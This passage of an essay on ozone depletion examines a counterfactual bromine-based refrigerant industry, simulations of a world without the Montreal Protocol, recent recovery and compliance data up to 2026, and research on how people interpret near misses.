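| Halon-1202 (CF₂Br₂) | 23 °C | 2.5 | 1.5 | 13 | 27 |
| Bromodifluoromethane (CHF₂Br) | −15 °C | 5 | 1.5 | 11 | 25 |

With constant emissions, the 60-fold difference falls to 1.5 for halon-1202, the closest bromine equivalent of CFC-12. That figure is somewhat too low, because fragile molecules release their bromine more completely once they reach the stratosphere. Short-lived gases can also matter more than scientists used to think. Packham (2015), in *Organic bromine compounds*, reports that until recently scientists had counted only long-lived gases as a threat to ozone. But the corrected figure for halon-1202 would still be far below 60.

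Short lifetimes would also have made the damage easier to stop. Ten years after all emissions stopped, about 90% of the CFC-12 in the air would remain, compared with 54% of the halon-1211 and 2% of the halon-1202. A world that had used halon-1202 could have suffered earlier, but if the cause had been identified, it could have recovered within a decade or two of a ban.

### Where the potency factor fails

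Scientists estimated *α* for an atmosphere with a little bromine and a lot of chlorine. Much of bromine's potency comes from the reaction between BrO and ClO, and a world that had never made CFCs would have had much less ClO. Its chlorine would have come from natural sources and from carbon tetrachloride, which Guan and colleagues put at 30 to 40 parts per trillion in 1950. BrO would therefore have reacted with ClO less often, and *α* would have been lower.

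At high bromine levels, another reaction could instead make a fixed *α* understate the damage. Two BrO molecules can react and release both bromine atoms, at a rate that depends on the square of the BrO concentration, so doubling the bromine would more than double the destruction by this route. Total loss also cannot keep rising in proportion to bromine, because the ozone would run out. The 7 to 13 parts per billion calculated above is far outside the range for which *α* was meant, and it cannot be converted into a loss in Dobson units.

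A model of the whole atmosphere could settle which effect dominates, but nobody seems to have published a simulation of a bromine-based industry. In the well-known simulations of a world without the treaty, emissions of the existing chemicals, and the chlorine they carry, keep growing. Crutzen's claim that bromine would have caused a catastrophe is therefore an expert's judgment based on sound chemistry, and the catastrophe's size and date are uncertain.

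Crutzen's claim that the loss would have come too early for scientists to understand is partly right. They would probably have noticed it sooner than they noticed the real one, because a worldwide loss would have affected Oxford and Arosa, where observers had been measuring ozone for decades. Explaining it would have been harder, since Crutzen's work on nitrogen oxides dates from 1970 and Lovelock's measurements from 1971. Halley's record began in 1956, so if Antarctic ozone had already been falling by then, the station would have had no normal years to compare with later ones.

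### Whether industry could have chosen bromine

Midgley's team had kept bromine on its list of eight possible elements. Midgley knew bromine well from his earlier invention, leaded petrol, which needed a bromine compound to carry the lead out of the engine. By the 1930s companies were extracting bromine from seawater to meet the demand.

But the team had good reasons to prefer chlorine. They expected to find the safest compounds near fluorine in the periodic table, and bromine is farther from fluorine than chlorine is. Bromine is also heavier, which raises boiling points. Replacing both chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with bromine gives a liquid that boils at about room temperature, above the range of 0 to −40 °C that Kettering had set. Two of the bromine compounds in the table, halon-1211 and bromodifluoromethane, do boil within that range, so the requirement made bromine less convenient but did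 not rule it out.

Price was a bigger obstacle. When Kevin Drum retold the story in Mother Jones in 2010, a reader named Daryl Cobranchi replied that DuPont used chlorine because it cost less. Drum accepted this in a footnote and wrote that the luck lay in chlorine happening to be cheaper. Neither gave any prices, but the way companies make bromine supports Cobranchi. Seawater contains roughly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, and the usual method of extracting bromine from brine is to add chlorine:

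- Cl₂ + 2 Br⁻ → Br₂ + 2 Cl⁻

Producers use up one chlorine atom for every bromine atom they obtain, so bromine made this way will always cost more per atom than chlorine. The extra cost would have mattered most in spray cans, where low cost was important and the customer released the whole contents.

Customers paid for bromine when it did something chlorine could not. Halons sold widely because bromine interrupts the chain reactions in a flame, and some very cold freezers used halon-1301 as a refrigerant. Halon-1301 does not burn and is barely toxic, so the safety checks of the time would not have kept it out of more machines.

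Bromine could also have done serious damage with only a small share of the market. Suppose halon-1211 had taken 5% of CFC-12's sales, by number of molecules. With emissions growing at 10% a year, each molecule sold would have had about 20 times the effect of a CFC-12 molecule, according to the table, so the halon would have contributed as much equivalent chlorine as all of CFC-12's actual sales. The total would have nearly doubled. A complete switch to bromine was unlikely at these prices, but a few more specialised uses were plausible.

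### What kind of luck this was

The evidence suggests that chlorine was a likelier choice than bromine, although some retellings describe the two as interchangeable. Chlorine was cheaper, lighter and closer to the part of the periodic table that Midgley's team was searching, and the same would have been true for any other company. If several firms had looked for a refrigerant in 1928, most would probably have chosen chlorine.

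The outcome was still lucky, because nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. None of the team's tests measured what a gas does at an altitude of 30 km. If bromine had been cheaper, the same careful team would have had no reason to avoid it. This supports the near-miss reading better than the coin toss does, because it does not depend on industry having come close to choosing bromine.

Crutzen's second history shows this more clearly. Companies used chlorine because of its price, which has nothing to do with how readily a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane. That reaction keeps most chlorine from destroying ozone, but chemists began to study its importance for ozone only after CFCs had been on sale for four decades. Chlorine could not really have behaved differently, but the people selling CFC-12 in 1931 did not know how chlorine would behave in the stratosphere.

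Industry's use of chlorine rather than bromine was only partly chance. Midgley's team wanted stable compounds, and bonds to bromine are generally weaker than bonds to chlorine, so the preference for stability tended to lead industry away from bromine, the more destructive element. But that preference also favoured CFC-12, which lasts a century in the air, over compounds that would have broken up within a few years and carried little chlorine to the stratosphere.

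## Simulations of a world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists have often simulated what would have happened if no treaty had restrained the industry that really existed, a scenario they call the "world avoided". Most of the well-known figures for what the Montreal Protocol achieved come from these simulations, and those figures depend heavily on how long the modellers assume production would have kept growing.

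### How to build a world-avoided simulation

Most modellers assume that production of ozone-depleting substances grows by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. At that rate, production in 2065 would be ten times its 1987 level.

They then work out how much of each gas would build up in the air and enter the amounts into a model of the atmosphere. The best models calculate chemistry, temperature and winds together, because each affects the others. For example, losing ozone cools the stratosphere, and colder air can speed up the loss.

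Finally, researchers run the same model with the chemicals following the path set by the treaty. Parker and Young call this second run the "world expected" in *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol*. Comparing the two runs with each other, rather than comparing one with reality, cancels many of the errors they share.

The 3% rate is a reasonable middle value because CFC production grew faster than that before 1974 and after 1982 but fell in between.

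The results also depend on the year in which a simulation starts. *The ozone layer* (Prather, Midgley and Rowland, 1996), the first study of this kind, assumes that CFC production grew unchecked from 1974, so it leaves out the effects of Molina and Rowland's warning as well as those of the treaty. At 3% annual growth from 1974, production of the two main CFCs would have reached 1.1 million tonnes in 1985, 60% more than companies actually made. At 10%, the average rate from 1950 to 1975, it would have reached 2.3 million. Later studies that start in 1987 include the effects of the warning and remove only the treaty.

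### Two-thirds of the ozone gone by 2065

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) uses a fully coupled model to simulate the atmosphere to 2065, with production of ozone-depleting substances growing 3% a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. NASA gives the final global average as less than 100 Dobson units, against more than 300 in the comparison run. That is less than half the 220-unit threshold for an ozone hole. Over the Arctic, April ozone falls from nearly 500 units to about 100.

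In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays about the same until 2053 and then almost disappears within five years. Air there rises slowly, and the changed circulation speeds this up from about 15 to 25 metres a day. Air cools as it rises and expands, so the region eventually becomes cold enough for the kind of clouds that release ozone-destroying chlorine over Antarctica. As ozone is lost, the air absorbs less sunlight and cools further, and more clouds form.

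There is little sign of the collapse beforehand. As ozone thins higher up, more ultraviolet light reaches the lower stratosphere, and until about 2045 this extra light offsets the heating lost as ozone there declines. The team also ran a simpler model, which produced the same collapse.

The date of the collapse is much less certain than the large overall loss, because it depends on when the air crosses a temperature threshold, and climate models often get stratospheric temperatures slightly wrong. Newman and colleagues also note that they set sea temperatures in advance, so the oceans could not respond to the warming that CFCs cause. They set the amounts of CFCs in advance too, although a faster circulation would have carried the gases sooner to heights where sunlight breaks them down, shortening their lifetimes.

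### Damage already avoided by 2013

In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues simulated the ozone layer using the actual weather from 1979 to 2013. To represent a world without the treaty, they changed only the ozone-depleting chemicals, which grew by 3% a year after 1987. Using actual weather let them compare individual years with satellite measurements. With the real chemicals, the model matched observed ozone closely.

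Without the treaty, ozone loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled by 2013, to about 15%, and the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger. The hole could not have become much deeper at its centre, because chlorine was already destroying nearly all the ozone in the lower stratosphere there each spring.

The Arctic would have changed most. In the unusually cold spring of 2011, satellites observed a minimum of about 230 Dobson units of ozone there, just above the threshold for a hole. In the simulation, the minimum fell below 120, and the hole covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about the size of the Antarctic hole. Smaller Arctic holes appeared in many other years. Crutzen's 1995 suggestion that a second hole could have developed in the far north was therefore realistic.

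Because this simulation uses real weather, its stratosphere cannot cool as it loses ozone. Chipperfield and colleagues think they therefore slightly underestimate the Antarctic loss.

### From ozone to sunburn and skin cancer

A common rule of thumb relates the strength of sunburning ultraviolet light, *U*, to the ozone overhead, *X*:

*U*/*U*₀ = (*X*₀/*X*)^1.2

where *U*₀ and *X*₀ are the values before the loss. Losing 4% of the ozone gives about 5% more sunburning light. According to an estimate that Chipperfield and colleagues quote, 5% more of this light eventually leads to about 15% more squamous cell skin cancers and 8% more basal cell ones, the two commonest types, if people spend as much time in the sun as before. The table extends that estimate to larger increases by assuming that cancers keep responding in the same proportion. The last column shows where increases of about that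 size occurred in their simulation of 2011.

| Ozone loss | Extra sunburning light | Extra squamous cell cancers | Extra basal cell cancers | Simulated location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 15% | 8% | Tropics |
| 6% | 8% | 25% | 13% | Australia and New Zealand, low end |
| 9% | 12% | 38% | 20% | Australia and New Zealand, high end |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 23% | United Kingdom |

These cancers would have appeared over decades, because skin cancer develops long after exposure. The effect on melanoma, which kills more people, is less certain.

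Measurements agree with the "world expected" simulations. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes a study of ultraviolet readings from 17 sites, mostly with clean air. The readings hardly changed between 1996 and 2018, as models that include the treaty predict. Without the treaty, ultraviolet light would have increased by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 over the latitudes where most people live, according to *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* (Neale, Lucas and colleagues, 2023). The agreement between readings and models is good evidence that the models work in conditions like today's, but it cannot test their results for an atmosphere with several times as much chlorine.

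In Newman and colleagues' simulation, the midsummer ultraviolet index at northern middle latitudes exceeds 30 by 2065, about three times its earlier level. Fair skin would burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15. The table's method should not be extended that far, because people would surely change how they lived.

The largest cancer totals are better read as a measure of added UV exposure than as a forecast of deaths. EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent 11 million melanomas and 432 million other skin cancers among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, and *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* gives EPA's figure of 2.3 million deaths prevented. Neale and colleagues point out that these estimates assume no change in how people behave in the sun or how doctors screen for cancer. An earlier EPA calculation gave 1.6 million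 deaths, and the agency's projections in the 1980s implied well over four million.

### Plants, carbon and 2.5 °C of warming

CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the extra ultraviolet light let in by ozone loss damages plants, so they absorb less carbon dioxide. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) combined the two effects by linking models of ozone, climate, plant growth and the carbon cycle. In the simulations, ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year until 2100.

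By the end of the century, plants and soils in the simulation hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, depending on how badly ultraviolet light harms growth. The carbon stays in the air as carbon dioxide and adds 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* uses a central figure of 0.8 °C and adds 1.7 °C from the greenhouse effect of the chemicals themselves, for a total of 2.5 °C.

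The plant estimate is the less certain part of this total. Eos notes that the models assume ultraviolet light damages all vegetation in the same way, although plants differ. The 1.7 °C may also be too high as a net effect. Losing ozone tends to cool the surface, which offsets some of the warming from CFCs, but scientists disagree about how much. Besl's *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves* reports a separate study that found the treaty prevented about 1 °C of warming by 2050. The climate benefit was largely incidental, because the negotiators were trying to protect ozone.

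### What action in 1975 would have gained

The simulations so far ask what would have happened with less regulation. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, asked what would have happened with more, sooner. They imagined that the whole world began to replace CFCs in 1975, the year after Molina and Rowland's paper, with these changes:

- Spray cans use 97% less CFC-11 and CFC-12.
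- Makers of soft foam give up CFCs almost entirely, and makers of insulating foam use half as much.
- Companies stop using CFC-113 as a solvent.
- From 1980, HCFC-22 replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration.
- Better servicing and recycling cut the remaining production by a quarter.

They allowed for the years that CFCs spend in foam and equipment before leaking, and compared the resulting equivalent chlorine with the real history.

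| | Middle latitudes | Polar regions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak equivalent chlorine | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Peak matches the real level of | 1987 | About 1985 |
| Recovery | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

The ozone hole would still have formed, though it would have been smaller and shallower, because CFCs released before anyone knew of the danger were already in the air and the scenario leaves carbon tetrachloride, halons and methyl chloroform unchanged. Chlorine would also have peaked at about the same time as it did. The climate would have benefited more, since the emissions avoided from 1975 to 2000 are equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 16% of global carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

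Willi and colleagues call their assumptions conservative. This is true for spray cans, since American companies made that change within a few years, but other parts of the scenario are more optimistic. The solvent that could replace half of CFC-113 use was announced in 1988, and the improved insulating foam in 1989. Companies might have found both sooner under pressure, but it is very unlikely that they would have done so in 1975. The scenario also needs every country to act at once, when most governments saw no reason to act. The 20 to 25 years are therefore closer to the maximum gain from early action on CFCs than to what a slightly faster political process would have achieved.

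### Whether production would really have kept growing

In the runs that end in 2065 or 2100, people keep making more CFCs every year while the ozone layer disappears. Eos points out that nobody in Young's scenario realises that CFCs are harming ozone, even when the effects become clear in the 2040s. Chipperfield and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that production would have grown until mid-century without some policy response. Young told Lancaster University that he hoped the world would never have reached the state his team simulated.

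Without the treaty, governments would surely have acted before ozone losses reached 67%. By 2011 people in northern Europe would have been living with a large Arctic ozone hole and noticeably stronger sunlight, and governments adopted the real treaty on much weaker evidence. The United States would probably have restricted CFCs by itself even if the talks had failed. The 67% figure therefore shows the damage the chemicals could have done but overstates how much the treaty alone prevented. The losses avoided by 2013 are a fairer measure, because governments could plausibly have argued for another 25 years, though this estimate also assumes that no country would have acted alone.

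Acting late would still have been costly. At 3% growth after 1985, companies would have made another 13 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the end of 2000 and 31 million by the end of 2013, on top of the 14.9 million they had already made. Allowing for what sunlight had destroyed, the air would by then have held roughly three times as much of the two gases as in the mid-1980s. If all emissions had stopped that year, the time needed to return to the mid-1980s amount would be

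*t* = *τ* ln 3

or about 55 years for a gas with an average lifetime (*τ*) of 50 years and 110 years for one that lasts 100. The air would have returned to that amount between about 2070 and the 2120s, and in the mid-1980s there was already an ozone hole.

Nobody can say when governments would have acted without the treaty, so simulating a range of late and partial responses would be more informative than assuming endless growth in emissions. Young and colleagues suggest using ozone to study the effects of a delayed or weakened policy, according to Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021).

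### One set of simulations, two readings

Andersen and colleagues call the treaty proof that people can organise to protect the global commons. The simulations support this claim insofar as the harm was real, large and already under way, and production could easily have kept growing for some years without controls. The early-action study also supports seeing the treaty as a success in one respect, because the ozone layer could still recover even though waiting until 1987 made the damage worse and longer-lasting.

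People who stress luck can cite the same results. A simulated catastrophe is evidence of a near miss only if the events leading to it were likely, and 60 years without any response is unlikely. A delay of 10 or 20 years is much more plausible. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the 2009 simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did, though he called himself naive about politics.

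The early-action study also shows that even a prompt worldwide response to the first warning would have come too late to prevent the ozone hole. In the simulated world, tropical ozone stayed almost steady for decades before collapsing, so local measurements would have given little warning. People would have known by then that ozone was disappearing elsewhere, but because CFCs last for decades in the air, banning them once the collapse had begun would not have stopped it.

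## Compliance and recovery up to 2026

Unlike in the simulation, chlorine and bromine levels over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole, as the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka noted in a report covered in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). At that pace, the rest of the decline would take another 50 years.

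The treaty's 198 members, 197 countries and the European Union, met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026. Meg Seki, head of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, told them that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances were gone. That percentage covers only the production and use that the treaty limits, so it excludes feedstock, the controlled chemicals that companies use as raw material for other products.

Scientists count the ozone layer as recovered when it returns to its 1980 level. The 2022 assessment expected recovery by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continued, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates are due for revision in the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its executive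 summary is already out, and the main report is due at the end of 2026.

### The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026

The ozone data from the last two Antarctic springs seem contradictory. The areas and South Pole readings in the table come from NASA and NOAA.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on a single day | 22.9 million km² | 27.1 million km² |
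| Lowest ozone over the South Pole | 147 Dobson units | 105 Dobson units |
| Rank | Fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |
| Polar vortex | Weaker than normal in August | Unusually strong and large |

WMO (2026) ranks the holes partly by ozone mass deficit, the mass of ozone needed to bring the entire hole up to 220 Dobson units. In 2025 the deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, 27% below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. Readers could wrongly conclude from the 2025 figures alone that the problem was nearly over, or from the 2026 figures alone that the treaty had stopped working.

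Weather accounts for most of the difference between 2025 and 2026. In August and September 2026, the atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were especially weak, according to NOAA (2026). The strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude farther from the pole than usual, so a larger area was cold enough for polar stratospheric clouds. In 2025 the vortex was weak and the air was warmer, so fewer clouds would have formed.

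Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 level. NOAA converts this to about 3.5 million km². If the estimate applies to the seasonal average, the hole would have covered about 28.5 million km², more than the 2006 record of 26.6 million. So the weather of 2026 favoured ozone loss about as strongly as in any year since monitoring began, and lower chlorine kept the hole from setting a record.

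The same estimate shows why two years say so little about recovery. A reduction of 3.5 million km² over 26 years is about 0.135 million a year. Between 2025 and 2026 the average area changed by 6.3 million, nearly 50 times as much. Suppose an observer fits a straight line to *n* years of areas that vary by *s* from year to year because of the weather. The standard error of the line's slope is

*s* × √(12/(*n*³ − *n*))

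If *s* is 3 million km², a yearly decline of 0.135 million km² would take 29 years to reach twice this error. If *s* is 4 million km², which is closer to the actual variation, it would take 35 years. An observer who started in 2000 and looked only at the area would therefore have to wait until about 2029 or 2035.

This helps explain why specialists can sound less confident than official announcements. Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Kovac (2026), in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*, that "we haven't really seen major improvements" and that the hole was healing more slowly than scientists had predicted. That is a fair description of the hole's area. Newman relies more on timing, since the hole has tended to form later in the season in recent years. But timing also varies, and in 2025 depletion began fairly early, with ozone disappearing fastest at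 the start of September, much earlier than in previous years.

### Separating recovery from weather

In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (*Nature*, 2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues avoided much of the wait by looking for a pattern instead of a single number. Chlorine destroys ozone in particular months and at particular heights, so if falling chlorine is causing the recovery, ozone should return at those same times and heights. A warm spring also raises ozone but is unlikely to produce the same pattern.

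The team first ran atmospheric models many times with the real decline in ozone-depleting substances. Each run had different weather, so averaging the runs removed most of the weather and left the expected pattern, which climate scientists call a fingerprint. The researchers then compared it with satellite measurements from 2005 onward. In outline, such a comparison adds up

*S* = Σ *F*(*m*, *h*) × *T*(*m*, *h*)

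over every month *m* and height *h*, where *F* is the trend the models expect and *T* is the trend the satellite measured. *S* is large only if ozone has risen where it should have. To find out whether it is larger than chance would produce, researchers calculate the same sum for simulations in which only the weather changes.

The observed pattern matched the simulated one. By 2018 the team could attribute the recovery mainly to the decline in ozone-depleting substances with 95% confidence. This is the best evidence that the treaty is repairing the ozone layer, because it does not depend on whether any one spring was warm or cold. It still relies on models to estimate how much the weather varies, and the match was strongest in 2018. Several large ozone holes followed between 2020 and 2023. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell told Axios that wildfires and large volcanic eruptions can make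 the hole bigger than normal, and those years had major examples of both.

Wang and colleagues also found that ozone-depleting substances make spring ozone more variable. When the air contains plenty of chlorine, a small difference in temperature can cause a large difference in ozone loss. Recovery is therefore hardest to detect in spring, when the damage is greatest.

### The illegal CFC-11

The fall in chlorine depends on countries following the treaty's rules. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues announced in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature*, that somebody was breaking them. By then the treaty had prohibited CFC production worldwide for eight years, apart from exempted uses.

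Scientists calculate world emissions of CFC-11, which can't be measured directly, from the amount in the air, how fast that amount is changing and the gas's average lifetime. Some emissions were expected because old foam and equipment leak, but they should have shrunk each year as the old stock ran down. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate between 2002 and 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half. The calculation implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or 25%.

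Slower removal could also have produced part of this result. CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there would alter its lifetime. In a model that included such changes, the rise in emissions could have been up to 50% smaller, but it did not disappear. Two other observations supported a new source. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. Air that reached the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii with extra CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals. The source was probably in eastern Asia.

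To find the source of the CFC-11, scientists needed stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Two stations were close enough, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. They measure the air many times a day, and CFC-11 rises briefly whenever the wind comes from a region that is releasing it. For each measurement, a computer model uses weather records to trace where the air had been and calculate how much a tonne of CFC-11 released in each region would have added to the sample.

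A made-up example with two regions shows how this leads to a location. On Monday, every thousand tonnes a year released in region X adds 2 parts per trillion to the sample, and every thousand released in region Y adds 1. The station measures 20 above background. On Tuesday the wind has shifted, the contributions are 1 and 3, and the station measures 15:

- 2*x* + *y* = 20
- *x* + 3*y* = 15

The only solution is *x* = 9 and *y* = 2, so X emits 9,000 tonnes a year and Y emits 2,000. Real studies solve for many regions at once, using thousands of measurements and allowing for errors in the wind data.

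In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. Emissions there were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The researchers found no significant increase in any other region they could monitor, but much of the world had no suitable station, so they could not locate the source of the remaining rise.

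In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted making insulating foam with CFC-11, which was cheap and effective. Chinese authorities then inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants.

Using air measurements, Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that world CFC-11 emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, about the same as the average before the rise. In a companion study, Park and colleagues found that annual emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017. They also found that emissions there of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had been higher than expected and fell a year or two before those of CFC-11. That order suggests factories in the region had been making CFC-11, not just releasing old supplies.

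The damage was limited, but it will continue because much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam and will leak over the coming decades. Park and colleagues estimated that the stock in eastern China had grown by up to 112,000 tonnes. If the production had continued, it would have delayed the recovery of the ozone layer.

On compliance, the case supports the view of ozone depletion as a governance success. The violation equalled less than 2% of 1974 world production of the two main CFCs, yet scientists detected it, and emissions fell within about a year of their announcement. But the violation had already gone on for about five years. The treaty relies on governments to report their production, and those reports did not reveal the violation. Finding the source depended on two research stations that happened to be downwind.

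### Emissions the treaty allows

The largest known threat to the recovery timetable now comes from the legal use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock. When governments exempted feedstock from the phase-out, they assumed that only 0.5% of it would escape and that its use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), as quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the feedstock escapes.

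Use of feedstock chemicals is 2.63 times what it was in 2000, and the share that escapes is 7.2 times the original estimate. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed level and the estimate had been right. Solomon, a co-author, told MIT that these chemicals are "a bug in the system".

Reimann and colleagues calculate that these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Down To Earth gives the new date as about 2073. The 2022 assessment gives an earlier date, 2040, for the world outside the polar regions, probably because it uses a different measure of recovery. The 2073 date fits a calculation of when equivalent chlorine returns to its 1980 level. Ozone itself can return sooner, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the gas reactions that destroy ozone there.

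The forecast depends on what industry does. Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* reports that the team expects the use of halon-1301 as a feedstock for insecticides and medicines to grow by 4% a year until 2050, which would nearly triple it from its 2024 level. Because the estimated delay comes largely from leaks, companies could shorten it by sealing their plants better, without giving up the products. Governments have been slow to require this. They postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, which also notes that aircraft still carry halon-1301 to put out fires because no effective alternative exists.

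### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty's newest controls, which governments agreed to in Kigali in 2016, cut HFCs in stages without eliminating them. These gases warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the Kigali amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), up from 173 in July.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Almost all members have met their first targets. One year of decline is too short to establish a trend, particularly with demand for air conditioning growing fast. The treaty's fund for developing countries has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries. At the 2026 meeting, members agreed on a further budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to cover HFCs and the remaining HCFCs, though $335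 million of this is unspent money from earlier years.

The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Seki told the members that they could avoid up to 1 °C. The higher figure also includes savings from more efficient cooling equipment, which the amendment encourages but does not require.

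Compliance is hardest to confirm for HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, and measurements of the air imply higher emissions than countries report. In Kigali, members responded by encouraging governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asking scientists for more analysis.

### Fewer stations to watch the air

Discrepancies like these are difficult to resolve because most regions have no station like Gosan. Members have been discussing new stations, mainly in the Global South, for several years. In Kigali they discussed who would pay for the stations, own the data and be liable. They agreed that the gaps mattered but adopted no decision because they could not settle the terms for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat is short of money, and warned in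 July that without changes its reserves would fall below the required level by 2031.

*Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer's recovery was falling. WMO gave the warning in September 2026, in the same week that it announced the small ozone hole of 2025. Long records from fixed stations allowed scientists to recognise the original loss, though only after years of delay. Satellites cannot fully replace these stations because scientists need ground readings to check the satellites' instruments. Closing a station also ends a record that nobody can reconstruct later. By the 2022 assessment's dates, the Antarctic record will need to continue for at least another 40 years to show whether the ozone has come back.

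## What a near miss is evidence of

The ozone layer is slowly recovering, partly because of circumstances that nobody planned. People can agree on this and still draw opposite lessons from it, as they can with almost any near disaster. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events that are too rare for statistics, and one of its examples is a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision. The near miss is evidence of danger because the two aircraft came close to hitting each other, but also of reliability because the pilot avoided the collision.

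March and colleagues argue that an organisation can learn more from a rare event by studying it in greater detail or by simulating what else might have happened. Researchers have done both with ozone. But an organisation also needs its members to agree on what an event meant, and the interpretation they can agree on may be wrong.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that most people find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager was short of time and had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three endings. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft could still send data because the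 sun happened to be favourably aligned. In the third, the sun's alignment was unfavourable and the craft failed.

The manager made the same decisions each time, and only luck saved the craft in the second ending. Participants still rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems, and rated both differently from the one who lost the craft. An organisation that judges its managers this way will not look into bad decisions until one ends in failure.

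A further experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on a day with a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. Driving through one carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel damage. Dillon and Tinsley also told one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

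Both groups still accepted the 40% figure, although the extra paragraph could have been a good reason to doubt it. Suppose the rover had survived three storms. The chance of that is 22% if each storm carries a 40% risk of failure, and 73% if the risk is 10%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now be 77% confident in the lower one. For the participants, however, the near misses made the same risk feel smaller. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and participants based the decision to drive on the felt risk.

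Expertise gives only limited protection against the sense of security that a near miss can produce. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later experiments with members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane than people who had not.

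### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

The effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses in three settings: a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

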